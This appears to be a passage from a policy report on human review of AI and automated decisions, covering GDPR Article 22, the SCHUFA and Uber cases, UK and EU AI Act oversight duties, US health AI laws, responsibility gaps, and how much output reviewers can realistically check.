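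Another option is to restrict what the AI can produce. Nolla's system uses photographs and structured answers to choose from approved treatments for acne, and fixed rules exclude pregnant patients, minors and severe cases. ChestLink either calls a film normal or leaves it to a radiologist. In both products the AI still has to interpret an image, which no written rule can fully check. But it is much easier for researchers to count the AI's errors when it chooses from a short list of outputs than when it writes a free-form letter.

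The way laboratories manage their rules is easier to copy. An organisation that wants to release AI output unread can have a named person authorise this in writing for a defined kind of output. It can hold all output during testing, send exceptions to someone with time to examine them, and give staff a way to stop release immediately.

Developers update AI systems often, so retesting after changes may be harder to keep up. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians had found it too cautious. A laboratory that widened its release limits would validate the new limits before using them. The review schedule in Doctronic's agreement does not restart when the software changes, although the state can impose further safeguards. A more permissive version could therefore begin issuing renewals based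 on physicians' reviews of a more cautious one.

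## What the law counts as human review

When a bank uses software to refuse someone a loan, European law often entitles her to have a person look at her case, but only if no person took a real part in the refusal. If a loan officer clicked "confirm", the bank may argue that she has already had a human decision. A nominal review can therefore both miss an error and deprive the applicant of her right to a proper review. Under most laws on the subject, the test is how much a person contributed to the decision, though under a few it is whether somebody read the text.

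### Article 22 and the token reviewer

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect, and the regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant one. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three exceptions, which allow an organisation to take such a decision if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

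In guidelines adopted in 2017, the EU's data protection authorities said that human involvement must be meaningful, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. They rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would let an organisation avoid the article with one click. They also read Article 22 as a prohibition, which binds an organisation even if nobody complains, though Rijo notes that the European Commission later tried to change this reading. The guidelines do not bind courts.

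In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty under the article so far, for making automated decisions about drivers without human review and for telling them too little about those decisions. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* explains that between 2018 and 2022 the company's systems deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were off. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, quotes the authority's deputy chair as saying the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being". Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine.

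It is harder to say whether a decision is automated when a company pays someone to click "confirm" on it. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on such a case, brought by drivers whom Uber had removed for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that their part amounted to much more than a symbolic act, and it treated the removals as automated.

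### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, sells lenders a score that estimates how likely a person is to repay. After a lender refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. The bureau gave only a general outline and treated the rest as a trade secret. It also argued that it had made no decision, because the lender chose whether to grant the loan.

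On 7 December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit bureau's score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court reasoned that the applicant's protection would otherwise have a gap. The bureau would not have to give her an explanation because it had only prepared the decision, and the lender could not give her one because it did not know how the bureau had calculated the score.

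The ruling covers nominal review because the Court considered what determined the outcome rather than who formally made the decision. If a loan officer's approval merely follows the score, the decision does not count as human. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused loan applications from consumers with low scores in almost all cases.

How often officers follow the software's recommendations to refuse is a better measure of their reliance on it than how often they agree with it overall. Suppose the software recommends refusing 100 of 1,000 applicants. An officer who ignores the software and approves everyone without reading the applications still agrees with it 90 percent of the time, close to the 100 percent of an officer who follows every recommendation. Among the 100 recommended refusals, however, the first officer's agreement rate is zero, while the second's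 is still 100 percent.

Even there, a high rate does not prove that nobody was reading, because an officer might study each file carefully and conclude that the software was right. The Court asked how much the score influenced the outcome, which is not quite the same as whether the officer examined the case. It did not say how strongly a lender must draw on a score, so an organisation with conscientious reviewers and an accurate model cannot be sure whether it draws on the model strongly enough for the ruling to apply.

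The case also involved two companies, so it is less clear what happens when one organisation both runs the software and signs the result. The gap that worried the Court is smaller there, because the organisation can explain its own system, but the Court's broad reading of "decision" would still seem to apply. It is also unclear whether generated text always counts as a decision. Filing a student's illness under timetable questions, as the university system did, was a judgement about her case, but a garbled medical note may not involve any decision when it is written, even if it does serious harm later.

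An applicant who suspects that nobody reviewed her case can ask for an explanation. In February 2025 the Court held, in case C-203/22, that an organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If it claims a trade secret, it must submit the claim to the competent authority or a court rather than refuse to answer. Three months later an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information, according to Rijo. But the applicant may learn little about what the loan officer did from an explanation of how the software works.

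### "Meaningful human involvement" in the United Kingdom

Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", even if a token reviewer signs it off. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The provisions have been fully in force since 5 February 2026.

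The Act also changes the consequences of failing the test. An organisation may generally take significant decisions without a person, provided that it tells the people affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits apply to sensitive information such as health data. For most decisions, a British company that admits its software decides alone can therefore continue if it offers these safeguards. This gives it less reason to invent a reviewer than an outright ban would, although pretending to have one would still let it avoid providing the safeguards.

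The Act does not define "meaningful". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, gives its view in draft guidance of 31 March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome, with discretion and authority to alter the decision
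- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should do this for every decision, before the organisation applies it to anyone. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count either. By that standard, the Australian official who filled in the template for Pintarich's letter would not have been meaningfully involved in the letter's statement about interest.

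The employee at the university would probably fail too, because she cannot consider the information behind the recommendation if she sees only a summary. The ICO's example of adequate involvement is a manager who reviews an employee's attendance data and then decides whether to issue a warning for lateness. The example assumes the manager really reviews the data. The draft tells organisations to keep a record of how the person was involved, but it does not set a minimum review time or require the record to show which documents were open.

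Under the ICO's draft, software does not make a decision if it merely applies a simple rule that a person has already set, such as a list of accepted payment cards. Cigna's list of matching codes is much longer, and it affects whether an insurer pays for medical care. A company with a similar system in Britain could still argue that people decided everything when they wrote the list, leaving no automated decision to review. The counterargument is that the system uses personal data to judge whether a treatment was necessary, which looks more like evaluation than checking a card.

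For the intelligence services, Parliament chose a much weaker test. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated even if the officer who could have objected never opened the file. The statute in effect allows tacit approval, and the contrast suggests that Parliament understood the difference between an opportunity to review and an actual review.

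#### The guidance is still a draft

Consultation on the ICO's draft closed on 29 May. Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) reported in August that the ICO planned to publish the final version that summer. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A separate statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, should follow in 2027. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that declare whether particular kinds of case have meaningful human involvement, so the test could become stricter or looser without a new Act.

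The ICO has evidence that organisations overstate their human review. SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* reports that an ICO study found many employers were probably relying on solely automated decisions. Many said that people reviewed the results, but Reed Smith describes that review as often inconsistent, superficial or unevenly applied. Arnold & Porter add that several employers did not know, or did not acknowledge, that their decisions were solely automated. Candidates rejected by those employers would have had no reason to ask for human intervention.

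### Oversight duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, requires companies to prepare for human oversight of "high-risk" systems before any dispute arises about who made a decision. These systems include those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 14 applies mainly to providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market. They must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, including by disregarding or reversing its output and by stopping it. Under the wording that Mishcon de Reya reproduce, the overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits and "remain aware" of automation bias.

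Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The support requirement may prove the most useful for overloaded reviewers, because a company that assigns a reviewer but provides only thirty seconds and a summary has arguably not met it.

Neither article generally requires a person to read each output. The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it.

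In December 2026 neither article applies yet. The amendments collected in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, leave the text of both alone but postpone the duties:

| High-risk system | When the oversight duties apply |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
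| Systems in use before the relevant date | Only once their design changes significantly |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, even without a design change |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the need for changes partly to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. Only one of the missing standards, on quality management, had appeared by October, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date. The amendments also softened an existing duty on companies to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI, so that companies must now only "take measures to support" that knowledge.

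The list of high-risk uses also leaves out much of the unread output in this report's cases, including output from ordinary coding agents and from software that sorts student messages. Even a listed use can be exempt if the system only performs a preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision, unless it profiles people. A provider who calls a drafting tool "preparatory" is predicting how carefully other people will read the drafts. The exception is also in tension with *SCHUFA*, where the Court refused to treat a score as mere preparation.

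In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act's automation-bias clause focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. This is a serious weakness, because the deployer sets the length of the queue. They also question how anyone could enforce a duty to make people aware of the bias. A regulator can inspect a training manual or an on-screen warning, but a reviewer who knows about automation bias may still miss an error, much as doctors trained in using AI did in the trial Ashoo describes.

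### Two laws that depend on reading

Under California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, a clinic, hospital or doctor's office that uses generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters must disclose this in the message and explain how to reach a human. Messages about appointments or bills are exempt, as are messages that a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed".

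The statute lets a clinic honestly send unread messages with a notice about AI, which tells patients to be careful. But the notice may put patients off, which gives the clinic a reason to claim that someone read the messages. The statute does not define reading or reviewing, set a minimum time, or require the clinic to keep a log or name the reader. If a patient complains, the clinic may have little evidence of review beyond a record that a doctor pressed "send".

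A doctor can also meet the condition and still send a harmful message. If the messages in Biro's experiment had been real ones in California, the doctors who read the faulty drafts and missed the errors would not have had to tell patients that AI was used. The exemption makes sense if reading usually catches mistakes, but if it doesn't, patients lose a warning and get little in return.

Texas's SB 1188, which took effect in September 2025, requires both review and disclosure. Health care practitioners may use AI for diagnostic purposes, including treatment recommendations, provided they review all records created with AI. They must also tell patients that they use it, even if they have reviewed the records.

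The review must be consistent with medical records standards developed by the Texas Medical Board, so proof of review depends largely on those standards. The statute does not mention opening the source recording or comparing the note with it. A signature may satisfy an inspector, but the faulty notes in Zhou's study were signed too. Because the duty is tied to diagnostic use, it is unclear whether it covers a scribe that only writes up what the doctor said. It more clearly covers a scribe that suggests a diagnosis.

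Both laws would be easier to enforce if regulators asked for audit logs. A log can disprove the claim that somebody read a message by showing that nobody opened it, but opening a message doesn't prove that the person paid attention to it. Regulators could therefore use logs to catch the worst cases of nominal review, but not to certify that a review was good. California's SB 1120 has the same gap for insurance denials.

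### Do oversight duties make bad systems look acceptable?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, thinks such laws can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some stress that officials may depart from the software's advice, and some demand meaningful human input. He argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. An agency can point to the supervising official to defend a tool that would be unacceptable without one. When the tool fails, the agency and its supplier can blame that official.

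Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

The experiments on automation bias support Green, but the medical evidence is more mixed. The transcriptionists in Zhou's study show that some people can review machine output well if they have the source material and their job is mainly to check it. Green's proposal allows for this, since an agency with similar results could present them as evidence. But his claim that people are generally unable to oversee algorithms is broader than the evidence supports.

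In *Humans in the Loop*, Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023) point out that a person in an automated process may have jobs other than correcting errors, such as answering for the outcome, giving reasons, or treating the people affected with dignity. A judge who explains a sentence benefits the defendant even if software would have chosen the same number of years. On this view, lawmakers should specify which job the person is there to do and provide what it requires, because a rule that only asks for "a human" may not get any of these jobs done.

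Defenders of oversight duties can also argue that such a duty is sometimes the only thing a court can enforce. In *Kisting-Leung*, the surviving federal claim relied on Cigna's promise that a medical director would decide. Without that promise, the patients would have had to challenge the list of codes itself, which is much harder for a patient. The Dutch authority likewise needed to show only that nobody had reviewed the output of Uber's fraud software, not that the software was inaccurate.

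"Only" is too strong in general, though. Utah can require results from one stage of a prescription pilot before the next begins, and the AI Act also has rules on testing, data quality and record-keeping. A duty to review is easy to enforce when there was no reviewer, but otherwise the regulator has to find out what the reviewer did, which is difficult if the organisation keeps poor records.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Green wants evidence that oversight works and his critics want somebody held responsible when it fails. To combine them under the AI Act, Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards refer to current research on automation bias. A similar condition could improve AB 3030. A clinic would keep the exemption from disclosure for routine messages if its doctors reliably caught errors in them, and lose it for messages about urgent symptoms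 if its doctors did not reliably catch errors in those.

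## Who answers for an output nobody reviewed

Laws on human review mostly determine when an organisation must involve a person. They often leave open who should answer when that person never looked, or looked and missed the error. Courts, regulators and employers have answered differently from case to case:

| Case | Who suffered | Who took the blame or the penalty | Who chose the default | Who could have changed it |
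|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pintarich* | The taxpayer | Nobody at the tax office | The tax office | The tax office |
| Cigna's PxDx | Patients, or the doctors and laboratories Cigna did not pay | Nobody so far, though Cigna is defending a lawsuit | Cigna's executives | Cigna and state regulators |
| False diabetes record | The patient | The employee who saved the wrong version | The practice and Anima, the software's maker | The practice and Anima |
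| Wingate's and Neals's rulings | The losing parties | A law clerk and an intern, in the judges' explanations | The judges | The judges |
| *JMOR* | The court, which lost time | The lawyer who filed the draft | The same lawyer | The same lawyer |
| *Payne* | Payne, whose appeal stalled | The prosecutor and her office | The trial court, by letting a party draft its order | The trial judge |
| *Torres Campos* | Torres | His opponent's lawyer, and Torres himself, who lost the appeal | The trial court, in the same way | The commissioner and the state's Judicial Council |
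| *Contreras* | A mother and her son | The trial judge, whom the appeal court took off the case | The trial judge | The trial judge |
| Amazon's December outage | Customers of one cloud service | The "user" who set the permissions | Amazon | Amazon |
| Uber's account bans | Drivers | Uber, which has appealed against its fine | Uber | Uber |

In *JMOR*, *Contreras* and the Uber case, blame fell on whoever had control. The same was largely true of the lawyers in *Payne* and *Torres Campos*, who could have looked up their citations before filing, although the judge and the commissioner who signed the orders were not penalized. Blame and control were most clearly separated at the London practice and in the two judges' chambers, where the explanations focused on a junior person's mistake even though someone else ran the process that let it through. In *Pintarich*, the office bore none of the loss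 even though it had all the control.

Penalties also depend on whom an institution has power over. A Florida appeal court can refer a lawyer to the Bar, but it has no obvious way to discipline the company whose software generated the fake case. A data protection authority can fine Uber. So whoever is penalized has done something wrong, but did not necessarily have the most control.

### Three accounts of why nobody answers

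The idea of a responsibility gap dates from Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*, which argues that machines that learn break the usual link between control and responsibility. To be responsible, a person must know the relevant facts and be free to choose between alternatives. An operator who runs a machine according to its manual accepts responsibility for it, because the manual explains what the machine will do. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. But a learning machine changes its own rules in use, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to traffic in the building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control over the lift to be justly held responsible.

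In a footnote, Matthias dismissed the obvious remedy of having a human expert check the machine's output and take responsibility for it. His example was software that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. If every such machine could have an expert to control it, he wrote, nobody would need the machine. The organisations in these cases did assign experts, at least on paper, but where they gave those experts more output than anyone could read, they recreated the shortage of experts that Matthias had assumed.

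Matthias's explanation does not fit the two oldest systems in the table. The Australian letter template and Cigna's list of codes did not learn, and anyone at either organisation could have worked out what they would produce. So there can be harm that nobody answers for even when the system is predictable. His argument fits generated text better, because a hospital can know that a language model will expand some abbreviations wrongly but cannot know in advance which ones.

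The problem of many hands is older than the responsibility gap. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described it in governments, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to software, which teams write and other people install and use. She also objected that companies claimed ownership of their programs while disclaiming liability for them.

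PxDx fits this description well. One team designed it, officials estimated the savings, lawyers approved it and doctors signed the denials. Each had some control, and each could assume that someone else had considered whether a patient needed the test. *Payne* also involved many hands, since the prosecutor, the defence and the judge all missed the fake cases. The Georgia Supreme Court still had little trouble deciding whom to penalise, because whoever files a document has a settled duty to verify it. Laboratories avoid much of the problem similarly, by having a named director authorise the automatic release of results before it starts.

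*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the opposite outcome, in which someone who had little control takes the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The Los Angeles Times reported that the accident was "Blamed Primarily on Human Error". It later emerged that managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters that clogged that night, and had told workers to cut corners when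 testing valves. A presidential commission recommended better control rooms but wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor "except for human failures".

The university employee who relies on a summary to approve a reply is in much the same position as those operators, because the screen leaves out what she needs to know. The London summariser is a less clear case, because this person could have saved the right version, but the phrase "human error" also drew attention away from the software. Amazon's "user error" likewise drew attention away from the lack of a second approver.

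The lawyers Barry Leff and Deborah Leslie chose the software, knew or should have known that it invents cases, and had the time and the means to check, so they are not in a moral crumple zone. Sympathy for overloaded reviewers should not extend to everyone who signs something without reading it.

### The reply that there is no gap

Some philosophers deny that learning machines create a responsibility gap, in which nobody is answerable for an error. Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that whether such a gap opens depends on human choices, not on how complex the technology is. On this view, an organisation can be answerable for an error it did not predict, because it chose to use the system, knew that such systems make mistakes, and decided what would happen to an output that nobody read. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, says in *Doctors want liability shield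 from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim 2026) that American courts are moving this way and finding companies that design, train and deploy AI systems responsible for what the systems do.

The table supports this reply, because every row has an entry under "who chose the default". A model may be unpredictable, but choosing the setting that releases its output is an ordinary administrative decision, and whoever made it could have chosen differently.

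But most of those entries are organisations, and knowing that Cigna chose a default does not tell us which of its employees deserves blame, if any does. The choice may also have been reasonable. Suppose a hospital tests a drafting tool thoroughly, gives its doctors the chart and enough time, and one wrong abbreviation still gets through. It would be hard to blame the doctor, the hospital or the developer. But the hospital could still pay the patient and change the process, and those who deny the gap can say they mean only this by answering for an output.

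Matthias partly agrees. He accepts that a manufacturer may be at fault for selling a machine without proper warnings, and notes that societies already spread the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. The two sides differ mainly over whether anyone deserves blame for an error that no one could have predicted. When nobody read the output, the no-gap reply is usually stronger, because the organisation could have predicted that a reviewer with thirty seconds per document would not read it.

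### Medical liability in 2026

In *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), the US Federation of State Medical Boards holds doctors "ultimately responsible" for how they use AI and says they should answer for any resulting harm. The boards license and discipline doctors but, as the policy acknowledges, do not regulate tools. The policy is guidance for the boards and does not decide who pays in a malpractice suit.

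Under the policy, a doctor who follows an AI recommendation should be prepared to explain why, even if the patient does well. If the doctor doesn't follow it, they should document their reasons and be ready to defend them. Generally, the reason should be that following the recommendation would have fallen below the standard of care. The doctor must also review AI-written records and will likely be accountable if an inaccurate one harms a patient. Failing to apply human judgement to an AI output is a breach of professional duty, so reviewing an output only as a formality breaks the policy even when the output is right.

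Ashoo questions whether doctors can still do what the policy asks. A doctor can quickly confirm that a cited study exists. Checking that the model interpreted the study correctly takes much longer, and checking that the conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits this patient may mean redoing the work. Under the policy, doctors accept responsibility "once" they choose to use AI. That is fair to a doctor who can decline the tool, but much less fair to one whose employer requires it.

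In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to protect doctors from liability if an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. Bettelheim reports that the association also wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to answer for errors by products they require doctors to use, and AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance. The insurance matters because a law that only shielded the doctor could leave the patient with nobody to sue.

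Contracts can already have that effect. Bettelheim describes an Alabama wrongful-death case in which the developer of a tool that screens for heart abnormalities escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. In Ireland, the Medical Protection Society has pointed out that AI providers sometimes limit or exclude responsibility for how their systems perform, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Liability ‘gap’ in AI health guidance* (2026). Under such terms, the doctor's review counts as a real decision whether or not the doctor has time to make one.

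The Medical Protection Society's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) warns that clinicians could become a "liability sink", an easy target for claims over tools they do not control. The Society, a member-owned organisation that helps doctors defend negligence claims, took this argument to British ministers in June. The term "liability sink" comes from earlier work that the Society helped to fund, Lawton, Morgan and Porter's *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (2024).

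The Society gives two hypothetical examples. In one, a GP follows an AI recommendation to raise a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, and the patient has a serious bleed. In the other, AI software finds nothing on a chest X-ray, and a radiologist, reassured by this, misses a lung cancer. The Society accepts that the GP remains responsible for prescribing, but thinks the developer should share the liability in both cases.

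Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, but it dates from a time when products were mostly physical objects. The Society thinks it does not cover standalone software, whereas the UK Human Rights Blog's *National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare* (2026) lists the Act among the laws that apply to medical AI, alongside clinical negligence. If the Society is right, a patient harmed by defective software has to sue the doctor or hospital for negligence.

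The Society wants Britain to follow the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026. The directive expressly covers software, lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes one too hard to prove, and bars companies from excluding liability by contract. It is expected to apply in Northern Ireland from 9 December but not in the rest of the United Kingdom. The health department said it would review the Society's recommendations, and NHS Resolution, which handles claims against English hospitals, is drafting guidelines on AI liability, according to eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors* (2026).

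The Society has an interest in moving these costs to developers, but it is correct that developers, not doctors, control the software. Strict product liability would do less to address unread output. The developer of a scribe could argue that its drafts are not defective because it sold them as drafts for a doctor to check. And strict product liability would not cover a hospital that gives its doctors too little time to check the drafts, because the hospital is not a manufacturer.

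### Why agreeing with the software is safer for the doctor

A doctor who reviews AI output properly will sometimes overrule it. Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026) reports evidence that jurors may punish this. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the experiment, in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist. One was over a missed brain bleed, and the other was over a missed chest abnormality in a patient who later died. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions, which differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants learned how often the AI makes mistakes.

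In the brain-bleed case, just over 56 percent sided with the patient when nobody mentioned AI. That fell to half when the AI had also missed the bleed, and rose to 72.9 percent when the AI had found it. In the chest case, 78.7 percent sided with the patient when the AI had found what the radiologist missed. The defence therefore gained a little when the AI agreed with the radiologist, but lost much more when the AI disagreed.

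A radiologist may see nothing on a scan that the software has flagged. She gains nothing by correctly dismissing the flag, and if she dismisses it wrongly, she is more likely to lose in court than if she had never used the software. If she defers to a false alarm, the patient has an unnecessary follow-up scan, which few people would sue over. Her safest course is therefore to defer, even when she is fairly sure the software is wrong. Bettelheim raises the worry that doctors will practise defensive medicine, ordering tests and treatments mainly to protect themselves.

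Some participants may have assumed the AI was always right. When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling participants how often its all-clear results are wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third. A hospital that measures its software's error rates could therefore give its doctors a better defence. But the participants read short summaries and did not deliberate, and in both cases the radiologist had missed something. The experiment did not test a doctor who follows bad advice.

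Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. The doctors mattered because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, not juries. Everyone read about a patient with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. The hospital's usual AI system had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

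The average ratings are easiest to compare by the dose the patient received:

| What the doctor did | American public | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Gave the standard dose, against the AI's advice | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Gave the unusual dose, as the AI advised | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Gave the unusual dose, against the AI's advice | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

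Among Americans, the AI's support added 0.42 points for either dose. German doctors gave it the most weight when the dose was unusual, adding 0.76 points. Among the German public, it made almost no difference when the dose was unusual. The patient came to harm in every version, so these differences do not reflect a better outcome.

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that doctors have a strong incentive to follow AI advice that matches standard care, but "strong" may overstate it. Every average rating was above the midpoint of 4, so participants found even the doctor who went against both the AI and standard practice fairly reasonable. The study also used a single scenario and measured opinions, not verdicts. Still, a small legal advantage can matter to a tired reviewer because agreeing is already quicker.

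The participants learned whether the doctor had accepted the advice, not how carefully the doctor had considered it. Outside an experiment, a doctor who clicks "accept" without reading may get the same credit for agreeing, unless the records show that nobody opened the file. The Federation tries to counter this by expecting doctors to justify agreement as well as disagreement, but its policy is clearer about requiring written reasons for disagreement. In Beck's experiment, people let more errors through when objecting took extra work.

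### Four things that can go missing

When people complain of an accountability gap, any of four things may be missing, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

A person can be blamed for an output only if they knew, or should have known, that it might be wrong and could have acted on it. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) adds that a person can be formally responsible for a judgement without being able to explain or defend it, as when a peer reviewer submits criticisms that a model wrote. The reviewer may deserve blame for submitting them, but cannot give the paper's authors the explanation they need.

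Answering for an output can mean compensating the person it harmed. Pintarich knew which office had sent the letter, but that office did not have to make good his loss. In the Medical Protection Society's examples, the patient gets paid, but doctors face a dispute over who should pay. Insurance or strict liability can provide the money without anyone proving fault. Professional discipline usually cannot, because suspending a lawyer does not compensate the other side.

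When something goes wrong, people expect an account of what happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that complex systems make it harder to work out who was responsible. The only record Cigna's patients could examine was a doctor's signature, until ProPublica published figures from internal documents.

**An unreviewed output needs someone able to correct the process that produced it.** The London summariser could correct one patient's record but could not stop the software from inventing another diagnosis. According to the UK Human Rights Blog, British rules introduced in June 2025 require manufacturers of AI medical devices to monitor them after sale and to investigate and fix serious problems. A hospital still has to tell the manufacturer about the errors it finds and correct its own workflow.

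Blaming the nearest person can make the last two harder to obtain. Ye cites interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists widely used AI to draft, summarise and translate but were reluctant to tell colleagues, who might think them lazy or careless, so their managers could not learn which uses helped and which led to errors. An employee who expects to be blamed for a false diagnosis also has a reason to correct it quietly. If that happens, nobody who could fix the software learns that it invented the diagnosis.

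## Controls that stop silence from counting as approval

Before choosing controls, an organisation has to know how much AI output its staff can check. An imaginary clinic's AI system drafts 400 letters and notes a day. One draft in twenty contains a material error, meaning one that could affect a patient's care. A proper check takes four minutes and catches 60 percent of these errors. Checking every draft would take 26.7 staff hours a day, but the staff can spare only ten, enough for 150 drafts.

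On an average day, 20 drafts are faulty. Staff read 7.5 of those and correct 4.5, missing the faults in the other three. The remaining 12.5 are among the 250 drafts that nobody opens. If the clinic releases unopened drafts by default, it sends out 15.5 faulty drafts a day. If it holds them by default, it sends out only three, but the backlog grows by 250 drafts a day.

Even if staff caught every error in the drafts they read, the release default would still let 12.5 faulty ones out, so telling staff to be more careful would not solve this. Naito writes the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L is the time each one takes to review and C is the time reviewers have. The clinic can stay within this limit by adding reviewers, producing fewer drafts or openly exempting some drafts from review.

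| Arrangement | Review hours a day | Drafts sent | Faulty drafts sent | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release default | 10 | 400 | 15.5 | Nothing |
| Hold default | 10 | 150 | 3 | 250 more drafts waiting each day |
| Hold default, enough reviewers | 26.7 | 400 | 8 | Nothing |
| Hold default, only 150 AI drafts | 10 | 150 | 3 | 250 documents for staff to write themselves |
| Hold default, 250 routine drafts exempt | 10 | 400 | 8.6 | Nothing |

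The last row assumes that the 250 routine drafts contain only one of the day's 20 errors. Staff then spend their ten hours on the 150 drafts that contain the other 19, and miss 7.6 of them. Compared with reading everything, the exemption lets 0.6 more faulty drafts through each day and saves 16.7 hours. If the clinic picked the 250 at random, 15.5 faulty drafts a day would again get through, so the benefit depends entirely on knowing which drafts are safer.

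Naito thinks hiring more reviewers may be enough in places like clinics, where the number of patients limits the work. It helps less where anyone can submit material. If the work grows by 30 percent a year, doubling the reviewers would be enough for only 2.6 years. Naito would limit submissions in such places, as one large preprint server did in 2026 when it restricted each person to two a month.

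Assigning two reviewers to every draft would make things worse at this clinic. The reviewers would get through only 75 drafts a day and catch about 3.2 errors, down from 4.5, even if their mistakes were independent. Their mistakes probably wouldn't be independent. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites earlier research in which people searching the same images tended to miss the same rare targets.

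### Deadlines and owners for waiting drafts

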